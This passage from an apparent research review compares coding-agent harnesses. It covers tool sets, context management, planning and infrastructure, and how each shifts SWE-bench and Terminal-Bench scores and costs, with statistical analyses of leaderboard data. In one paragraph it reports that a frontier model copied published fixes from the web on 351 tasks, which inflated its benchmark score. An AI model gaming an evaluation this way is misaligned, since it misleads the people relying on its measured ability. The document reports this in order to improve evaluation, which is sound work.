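A third comparison also found that the tool set affected cost much more than success. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Yang, Yu and Desell ran Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with the shell in place of the editing tools, and with a single tool for executing code. For each agent and type of task, pass rates with the three tool sets were within three percentage points of each other. On SWE-bench tasks, Codex cost 19.9% less with the code tool than with its usual tools. Claude Code cost 14.4% more, but that increase was not statistically significant.

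It can also be hard to remove a tool from a finished product. Codex has no setting that disables its patch tool, so Yang and colleagues told the model in the prompt not to use it. In the runs they audited, the model used the tool 4 and 7 times in the two restricted conditions and 344 times in the normal one. The instruction worked, but it is part of what the experiment tests, like the instruction to prefer CodeGraph.

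### Context handling and the size of the window

Fan and colleagues' largest effects came from context handling. The table compares the plain version, which stops when the window is full, with the average of the four strategies that shorten the conversation. The scores are averages over the four models on SWE-bench Verified:

| Window | Gain from managing context | Plain runs that overflowed |
|---|---|---|
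| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 points | 78.7% |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | not averaged here |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | not averaged here |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 8.7% |

Fan and colleagues report the average overflow rate only for the smallest and largest windows. None of the managed runs overflowed at any window size. Most plain runs at 32,000 tokens ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code, so the gain comes mainly from letting runs continue.

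The gain also depends on the baseline, and a harness that stops with an error is the weakest one. The gain would probably have been much smaller against a harness that dropped the oldest messages.

The four managed strategies solved similar numbers of tasks, and the combined one was usually the cheapest. Letting the model recall old output brought no improvement, but in 36 of the 64 settings that offered the recall tool, no model ever called it. As with optional search tools, the result is weak evidence about whether the recalled text would have been useful.

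Shortening the conversation can save money even with a wide context window, depending on when the shortening starts. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) gave SWE-agent windows of 122,000 to a million tokens and hid all tool output older than the last ten turns, which roughly halved the cost in four of five model configurations. In Fan's experiment, replacing old output in a 128,000-token window saved almost nothing, presumably because the harness started replacing it only when the window was 85% full. In *The Complexity Trap*, the SWE-bench Verified score of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fell from 40.4% to 36.4% when old output was hidden, and to 31.4% when a model summarized the old turns instead. The other four configurations' scores changed by less than three points with hiding.

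A context limit can confound experiments about other factors. Suppose a team compares whole-file edits with search-and-replace in a harness that stops at 32,000 tokens. Whole files fill the window sooner, so more of those runs end early, and whole-file editing looks worse even if the model writes the format perfectly. The same could happen to a search tool that returns long results. The team can detect this by counting the runs in each condition that reach the limit and repeating the comparison with a larger window. Fan and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests of tools and planning by using a context strategy under which no run overflowed.

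### An effect measured at one baseline

Planning helped the weakest model and mainly reduced costs for the strongest. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the 30B model's resolve rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the to-do list, half of that model's runs ended within about five turns, and 68.6% ended without an edit. For the 550B model and Mistral, planning cut costs by about 30%, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit. Their scores fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, but neither drop was significant.

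Fan and colleagues measured the effects of removing planning and removing tools separately, each time with everything else switched on, so each is a conditional effect that holds for that setting of the other components. For the 30B model, removing planning lowers the score by 11.6 points and removing the tools lowers it by 15.0. If the two losses added up, removing both would take the model from 25.2% to −1.4%, which is impossible, so at least one of the losses must be smaller once the other component is gone. This makes sense because both removals cause runs to end before an edit, and a run that has already ended early because of one removal can't be lost again to the other.

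A change that helps in one setting can also hurt in another. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Liu tested short reasoning tasks, not coding, and found that adding a self-evaluation prompt to an agent with tools lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model and raised that of a 70-billion-parameter one. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on writing whole repositories. Structured tools helped fairly reliably, but compressing the context could make results worse. The compression budget was 350,000 tokens, so compression probably prevented less overflow than it would have with a smaller budget, but it could still discard details.

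To learn whether two components interact, an experimenter also has to run their combinations, using a factorial design. Without those runs, it is safest to report an ablation result with its baseline. For example, planning raised the 30B model's score by 11.6 points with the full tool set, managed context and a 128,000-token window.

### Two configurations of Yuj

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, also studied context pressure, but changed several rules at once. Lewis compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. The control shows the model its whole conversation and stops when the window is full. The treatment adds a package of rules:

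- Once the prompt fills half the window, the harness shortens older tool results. The newest four stay whole, and the older a result is, the less of its beginning and end remains.
- A detector looks for patterns such as a command that keeps failing in the same way. When it finds one, the harness tells the model to try something else.
- Safeguards rewrite test commands into the expected form, block forbidden commands and trim oversized setup output.

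The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once in each configuration, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. Lewis repeated the comparison at three window sizes:

| Window | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Only treatment | Only control | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 | < 0.0001 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 | 0.06 |
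| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

With the smallest window, the split of 34 to 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The package also helped three other models with that window, without further tuning. One of them, Devstral, went from 22 solved tasks to 53. With the largest window, the configurations' results still differed on 19 tasks, but neither configuration had an advantage. Lewis ran the three comparisons one after another, so other changes between them could have contributed to the trend, though the trend matches what Fan and colleagues found.

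The evidence is weaker for repositories outside the test, because the 169 tasks come from only 11 repositories and tasks from the same one may succeed or fail for similar reasons. When Lewis compared results by repository instead of by task, the treatment solved more tasks than the control in six repositories, the same number in five and fewer in none. That gives p = 0.0625 after a correction for multiple tests.

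The treatment also did more work. With the smallest window, it took 6,517 turns in total, against 3,280 for the control, and used more than twice as many prompt tokens. Lewis counts this as part of the effect, because the control usually did less only when it had run out of space in its context window. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to switch the package on, but the comparison doesn't show whether the package makes better use of a fixed number of tokens.

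The experiment also doesn't show which rule was responsible. Three groups of rules can be on or off in eight combinations, and Lewis ran only two, all off and all on. The gain of 29 tasks is the sum of three separate effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction among all three, and the total alone isn't enough to separate these seven effects. Shortening may have produced the whole gain, or it may have produced a larger gain that another rule partly cancelled.

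With the smallest window, the harness shortened old results in 140 of the 169 treatment runs and rewrote commands in 117, but responded to the detector in only 31, so those responses are unlikely to account for most of the gain. With the largest window, there was little need to shorten results, but the detector and safeguards were still on, and the treatment had no advantage. This suggests that the detector and safeguards do little when there is plenty of room, but they could still help in a small window, for instance by keeping long output from filling it.

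Lewis proposes a follow-up that would isolate one rule. Both configurations would shorten old results and use the safeguards, but only one would deliver the detector's message to the model, so any difference would come from the message. The effect would still be conditional on the rest of the harness, and the message might matter more in a harness where old errors pile up.

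## Swapping the whole harness under the same model

Many comparisons replace the entire harness, for example by running Claude Opus 4.5 in a research harness and then in Claude Code. Such a swap shows how much a published score depends on something other than the model, but not which component is responsible. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect, reporting gaps from less than one percentage point to 48.

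### Where the largest gaps come from

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They collected gaps such as these from leaderboards and company reports:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | o4-mini | 6% | 54% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
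| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 12% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% | 72–75% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% |

The first three rows come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs many models on nine benchmarks with shared infrastructure. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard uses 50 tasks and two harnesses, SWE-agent and a generalist agent that the project also uses for customer service tasks. Nearly every score comes from a single run. One agent with Claude Opus 4.1 ran twice and scored 54% and 68%, so single runs are very noisy here, but gaps of 34 or 48 points are too large to be luck.

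The scores near zero suggest that the model and harness failed to work together. On the same leaderboard, o3 solved 46% of tasks in one harness and none in the other, and the run that solved none cost more ($586 against $483). Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is, and they mention that a change to OpenAI's API broke several harnesses for o3 and o4-mini until the team repaired them. A similar fault might explain the near-zero scores, or the models may have been unable to use the generalist's tools. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that some models in their own tests often couldn't call the tools at all. Such gaps are real, but they don't measure how much a good harness improves on one that already works.

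The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 come from different teams. The lower one is on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues took the higher one from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents. Morph has since dropped the figure, but a chart by Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. The two runs may therefore have differed in machines and time limits as well as in harness. Even within Scale's leaderboard, some models had 50 turns and others 250, and only the top five entries used mini-SWE-agent.

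A third measurement makes it harder to attribute the difference to Claude Code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports 51.4% for Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, a very simple harness that offers only a command line. That score is 5.5 points above Scale's figure, which is more than half of the 9.5-point gap. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the conditions of the runs.

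Other entries in Zhang and colleagues' collection are before-and-after scores from people improving a harness. One effort raised a score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. Part of these gains can come from tuning that helps only on the benchmark. *SWE-rebench* (2025) raises this concern about SWE-bench, because teams often develop harnesses on some of its tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of three harness configurations on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination of model and configuration. The minimal configuration kept the whole conversation and never retried a failed tool call. The middle one shortened old context, simplified the tools and added retries. The full one also checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. From minimal to full, scores rose by 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and by 8.5 points each for GPT-5.4 and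 Kimi K2.6.

These gaps are more trustworthy than the collected ones because one team ran everything on the same tasks. But each attempt could take only 50 steps, and in the logs the minimal configuration often ran out of steps after finding a plausible fix. Even with the full configuration, Kimi K2.6 solved only 60.5% of the tasks, while Morph lists a self-reported 80.2% for it on the whole benchmark. The experiment may therefore mostly measure how well each configuration works under tight limits.

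### Smaller gaps on the same tasks

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences for two of their three models. Their benchmark is a cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro's public set, with 642 tasks. They repaired or removed 480 of the original 731, mostly because the tests required something the instructions didn't mention or the grading setup was faulty.

They ran three open-weight models once per task in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Each attempt had 50 minutes, a context window of a million tokens and no turn limit. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, the other two have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

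| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Paired tests support a clear effect only for Inkling, which solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. The same counts for Kimi K3 were 17 and 6 (p = 0.03), a difference that would not be significant after correcting for the study's nine comparisons. A gap of a point or two between single runs is also within normal run-to-run variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzes 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and finds that a single-run score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

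The harness had a larger effect on token use, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a smaller study by the research centre imec, found the same pattern when it compared Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. With Qwen3.8-27B, the three harnesses solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks, and with GLM-5.3-Flash they solved 32, 33 and 32. But the GLM runs cost $22.80 in GPU time with Codex and $45 with either of the others. The figures for Pi leave out runs in which agents kept repeating themselves until a four-hour limit stopped them, although a developer would have paid for those runs too.

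### How a high score hides differences

Harnesses can't differ in solve rate on tasks that a model solves in all of them. Kimi K3 solved 97.7% of tasks in OpenCode, so even a perfect harness could add only 2.3 percentage points.

Kimi K3 failed 15 tasks in OpenCode and 26 in Pi, a gap of only 1.7 points because it solved nearly all the tasks in both. Its odds of success (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) were about 1.76 times as high in OpenCode as in Pi. If the same ratio applied to a model that solved half its tasks in Pi, switching to OpenCode would raise its score by 14 points, from 50% to 64%. However, the ratio is very uncertain because there were so few failures.

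Dan and colleagues also report results for 51 hard tasks, which they chose mainly because several families of models had failed them:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Inkling | 29 | 21 | 32 |

On the hard tasks, the gap grows to 11 tasks (22 points) for Inkling and to four tasks (8 points) for Kimi K3, though Kimi K3's gap could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 shows almost no difference even here, so a ceiling effect alone doesn't explain why its scores are so close.

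*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, compares these two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. The comparison uses a measure that is not capped at 100%, the model's estimated time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time.

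When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, which is a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, but Triframe's lead was not statistically significant. METR compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses had seemed to work better for that model in preliminary results. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens to see whether its budget had been too small, and the estimate barely changed.

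This may be partly because both companies design these products for use with a person present. In many runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

The disagreement therefore comes partly from researchers' choices of models and harnesses. Strong models tend to get similar scores across harnesses that work properly, while weaker models can score much lower in some harnesses than in others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also says the effect is larger for weaker models, but it reports gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Both were strong models in 2025, so it is too early to treat small gaps as the rule for strong models.

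### A 40-fold gap in tokens

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reported a far larger difference in cost than either Dan's team or imec did. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The prompts were nearly identical, and each attempt had a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Qwen solved | MiniMax solved | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
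|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The gaps in pass rate are 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks even the largest is weak evidence of a difference. OpenCode seems to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

That ratio depends on Goose's token count, which is probably incomplete. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 tasks at 28,142 tokens per solved task, or about 675,000 tokens across all 50 attempts. That averages 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or about 750 per turn, which seems too few to cover both the resent conversation and the new reply. The same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000 tokens per turn, which is believable.

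Vats and Golev took the token counts for OpenCode and Goose from different records. For OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, they added up prompt tokens, completion tokens and cached tokens, which are parts of the prompt that the provider has already processed. For Goose, they used a single total reported by the harness. That total might cover only the last call of each attempt, since 13,500 tokens is a plausible length for one call. The sums for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK might also be too high, because many providers already include cached tokens in the prompt count. Vats and Golev consider the ratio safe because it compares totals, but that holds only if the totals count the same things. OpenCode may well use more tokens than Goose, but this experiment doesn't establish how many more.

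Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a 40-turn limit, while OpenCode had none. This difference probably explains little of the token gap, since 88% of OpenCode's attempts with Qwen and 71% with MiniMax stayed below 40 turns. It does affect the paper's comparison of how each harness fails, because OpenCode could not fail by running out of turns.

The counts of solved tasks also differ between two of the paper's tables. The table of pass rates lists 24 solved tasks for Goose with Qwen and 19 with MiniMax, but the table that sorts attempts by outcome lists 23 and 17. The MiniMax counts for the other two harnesses differ too. With the second table's counts, the largest gap in pass rate would be 10 points instead of 8. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Some attempts may have passed the tests and then ended with an error, which would put them in different groups in the two tables.

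### Conditions that change along with the harness

Some of these differences have little to do with how well a harness helps a model write code. In Dan and colleagues' study, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit. A two-minute test suite would therefore be cut off only in mini-SWE-agent. Models in that harness sometimes ran long jobs in the background and spent part of their time waiting for them. The limit is mini-SWE-agent's default setting, so it belongs in a comparison of the harnesses as people use them, but it would confound a comparison of a plain shell with structured tools.

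A less visible problem was that Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader then crashed, which counted as a failure. Kimi K3 had five of these crashes in Pi and two in OpenCode. With matching versions, OpenCode's lead of 11 tasks for that model might have been about three tasks smaller. Pi and OpenCode also failed to install on some task images until the team patched them.

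A harness can also change between runs. While imec was testing, an update to Claude Code broke the reuse of previously processed context. The faulty version could reuse about 30% of the context, compared with 97% for the corrected one. Researchers who recorded only the name "Claude Code", and not the version, could not explain the resulting jump in cost.

Network access can distort scores even more, because the fixes for many benchmark tasks are public. On the original 731 tasks, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked access, the model still solved only 237 of those. The 114 lost tasks equal almost 16 points, more than most of the harness gaps above. A harness that lets the model reach the web could therefore score higher than one that doesn't, without being any better at programming. The team's protocol therefore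 lets the agent contact only the model while it works.

Where grading happens matters for a similar reason. If the grader runs in the container in which the agent worked, changes outside the agent's patch can affect the result in either direction. For their main leaderboard, Dan and colleagues therefore applied the patch to a fresh copy of the task and graded it there. In the harness study, however, they graded each attempt once in the agent's own container. Fresh containers would probably have prevented the Node crashes.

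Even the amount of memory and processing power can change a score. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least resources (p < 0.01). Anthropic tested six setups, according to ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, such as those from an overloaded container. Above three times, the extra resources helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed.

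Giving every harness the same container doesn't fully remove this problem. A harness that encourages the model to run a large test suite needs more memory than one that doesn't, so a tight limit could penalise only the first. Terminal-Bench's maintainers dealt with this in version 4.0 by running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. They also raised the time limit to eight hours for every task. Under their numbering scheme, any change to an agent's resources requires a new major version and fresh runs.

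### What a fixed minimal harness controls

Evaluators who want to compare models usually run them all in one simple harness. SWE-bench does this with mini-SWE-agent in its bash-only comparison, and CAIS does it with Terminus-2. Every model gets the same prompt, tools and loop, so no company can gain an advantage by tuning its own product to the benchmark. This was once rare. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models in the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks.

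The programmer Simon Willison points out that comparing models in the same harness is fair to the models but doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses. Epoch AI accordingly recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what current AI can do at its best.

A simple harness treats models equally, but it may suit some better than others. CAIS ran three OpenAI models on all 731 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in both Terminus-2 and OpenAI's own Codex:

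| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The full GPT-5.4 leads the nano version by 13.1 points in the Terminus-2 harness but by only 2.6 in Codex. A developer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would conclude that nano is far weaker, although the two are close in Codex, the product built for it.

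Claude Opus 4.5 seems to lose nothing in the minimal harness, scoring 51.4% in Terminus-2 against the 51.6% that Anthropic reported. Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 when both run in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 in Codex is about three points ahead of either Opus score. The order of the two models therefore depends on the harness, though neither lead is large.

CAIS doesn't explain why the smaller OpenAI models depend so much on Codex. One reason may be that OpenAI trains its models to edit with the kind of patch tool that Codex provides and Terminus-2 lacks. Codex also has its own instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Testing the same models in Terminus-2 with only the patch tool added would help separate these explanations.

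The strongest recent models appear to need only a simple harness for familiar tasks. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. A better harness could barely raise these scores, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. On harder tasks, mini-SWE-agent might hold some of these models back more than others.

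## Separating model and harness effects in leaderboard data

Public leaderboards hold hundreds of runs that combine many models with many harnesses. Nobody planned these combinations as an experiment, but statistical analysis can sometimes separate the effects of model and harness if enough models ran in more than one harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applies this approach to 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

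### One formula for every run

Bulut's method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from the same answers. Here the test takers are runs and the questions are benchmark tasks. If p is the chance that a run solves a task, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + harness effect + pair effect − task difficulty

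The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when the chance of success is 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

- The model effect is what a language model contributes in every harness.
- The harness effect is what a harness contributes with every model.
- The pair effect is whatever the other two leave unexplained about a run's ability. A harness tuned to one family of models would produce one. So would luck, or two versions of a harness submitted under the same name.
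- Task difficulty is the same for every run.

A run's ability is the sum of the model, harness and pair effects. Bulut assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution and estimates its variance. Each variance divided by the sum of all three is the share of the spread in ability that comes from that kind of effect.

### When the data can divide the credit

Suppose four models have these abilities, in log-odds (the numbers are invented):

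| | Harness X | Harness Y | Harness Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
| **Model B** | 0.6 | 0.0 | |
| **Model C** | | | 1.5 |
| **Model D** | 1.4 | | |

A is 0.4 ahead of B in both harnesses, and X is 0.6 ahead of Y with both models, so we can separate the two effects and see no interaction between them. Three of these four runs would have been enough to estimate both effects if we assumed no interaction, but testing that assumption requires the fourth.

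Model C and harness Z ran only with each other, so their separate effects are unknown. C could be an excellent model in a mediocre harness, or a mediocre model in an excellent one. Model D is easier to assess because other models also ran in harness X. D is 0.4 better than A if X suits both equally well, but the table doesn't contain the data needed to check that assumption.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove the general rule that if models and harnesses don't interact, the data identify the difference between any two models connected by a chain of shared harnesses. A full factorial design, which runs every model in every harness, also shows the interactions. *Harness-Bench* (2026), for example, ran each of ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 general tasks.

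SWE-bench Verified is far from a full grid of models and harnesses. Of Bulut's 111 models, 93, like C and D, appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran with only one model. Some of the gaps exist because teams did not disclose the model for 34 runs, and Bulut had to count each of those as a separate model.

The software still produces an estimate for a run like C in Z. Because it assumes normal distributions, it divides the run's above-average ability roughly in proportion to the overall variances. If models account for 53% of the variance across the leaderboard, it attributes about 53% of that above-average ability to C, whatever C's true quality.

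Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a "connected core" of 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 harnesses. To find it, Bulut removed every run whose model appeared with only one harness or whose harness appeared with only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained.

### How the variance divides

| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
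| Only runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| Connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The shares for the SWE-bench core are very uncertain. Bulut's 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair. The harness interval includes the 38% estimated from all runs. On Terminal-Bench, where over half of the models ran in more than one harness, the intervals for all runs are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the harness and 2% to 6% for the pair.

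The fall in the harness share from 38% to 14% is also due more to the models than to the harnesses. The estimated harness variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. The ten models in the core apparently differ more in ability than those on the whole leaderboard, which makes every other share smaller. The harness effect is still not small in absolute terms. A variance of 0.85 means a standard deviation of 0.92, so a harness one standard deviation above average would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%.

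The pair share is sensitive to bad data. Bulut found two runs whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. One run, with Gemini 3 Pro, reported a score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including both runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Only 41 of the 168 runs Bulut first collected reported a score to check against, so there may be more errors like these.

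Hardy and colleagues used a similar method but reached a less certain answer. They analysed the nine benchmarks of Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, most of which do not test software engineering. The standard deviation was 0.78 across models and 0.79 across harnesses, but the interval for harnesses ran from 0.06 to 1.74. Eleven of the 13 harnesses had run on only one benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models ran in both harnesses (Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning setting as a separate model).

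They also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, reliability was 0.993 for ranking complete systems but only 0.543 for ranking models independently of the harness. More tasks would hardly help. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

model variance / (model variance + pair variance / number of harnesses)

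The limit for this benchmark is 0.552. More tasks reduce the noise in each score, but a model that happens to suit one of the two harnesses keeps that advantage on every task. The leaderboard would need more harnesses to average out that advantage.

### Predicting runs that nobody has made

Bulut tested these estimates by setting aside a fifth of the SWE-bench runs at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing scores. For 36 of these runs, both the model and the harness appeared in the remaining data, but never together. On those runs, the predictions missed the resolve rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Using the average score of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so including the harness did not improve the prediction.

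Including harness effects made predictions slightly more accurate on Terminal-Bench. For 102 runs whose model and harness both appeared in other runs, the average error was 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 when the model's average score was used as the prediction. On both benchmarks, the error grew to about 11 points when only the model or only the harness appeared in other runs.

Terminal-Bench's developers ran many models in their own harness, Terminus 2. As another test of the model effects, Bulut estimated them without those runs and compared them with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both figures.

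When a team had submitted the same model-harness pair more than once, Bulut's 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result for only 58% of those runs. Part of the formula's pair effect must therefore come from new versions, different settings or luck, rather than from how well the model and harness suit each other.

### Does the best harness depend on the model?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use the same formula without the pair effect and conclude that models and harnesses contribute independently. They base this on how well the formula predicts held-out results, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula's AUC was 0.939, only 0.001 lower than that of a version that gave every combination of model and harness its own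 ability.

This shows that such predictions do not need interactions, but interactions may still exist. AUC depends mostly on knowing which tasks are hard. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with whichever was larger, AUC was still 0.937. Under that rule, improving the weaker of the two would make no difference. Since AUC barely differs between such different rules, a moderate interaction could easily go undetected.

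Their data also make interactions between model and harness hard to detect. Across their four benchmarks, 46 of 72 harnesses appear only once, so anything unusual about how one of these harnesses works with its model can be counted as part of the harness effect. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of harnesses per model may explain the good fit, and warn that the two effects may not stay independent as companies train models alongside specialised harnesses.

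Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tested for interactions directly. They looked for cases in which the same two harnesses had run with the same two models, and compared the gap between the harnesses:

interaction = (harness 1 − harness 2, with model A) − (harness 1 − harness 2, with model B)

Six of the nine interactions were significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of these may come from measuring gaps in tasks solved rather than in log-odds. EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet, but a constant gap in log-odds also produces smaller gaps in tasks solved as scores approach 100%.

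A reversed ranking is stronger evidence, because no change of scale can produce one. Liu and colleagues found two, both involving EPAM's agent, which did better than Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse than both with GPT-4o. According to Bulut's figures, GPT-4o solved 26% of tasks in EPAM's agent and 38% to 39% in the other two.

Both reversals rely on EPAM's result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is unusually variable. EPAM's three submissions of that pair solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263, and found an interaction of 75.5 tasks in the comparison with Agentless. The lowest submission would have given an interaction of 10.5 tasks, and the highest 126.5. As they point out, their significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between runs. When they used each pair's best submission instead of the average,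 five of the nine interactions were still significant.

They also report that a formula without interactions fits 20 combinations of model and harness almost perfectly (R² = 0.989). The close fit is weak evidence against interactions, because with ten harnesses and seven models the formula has 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores.

Experiments with planned combinations of model and harness give clearer evidence. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On that set, the gap between OpenCode and Claude Code differed between models (p = 0.002), as did the gap between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (p < 0.001). There was weaker evidence that the gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed between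 models (p = 0.06).

OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a separate set of 45 hard tasks. Liu and Han link Qwen's deficit to replies that were cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. An interaction between model and harness can thus have a cause that a software update could remove. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tested three models in six harnesses, also found that a model's relative performance depends on the harness.

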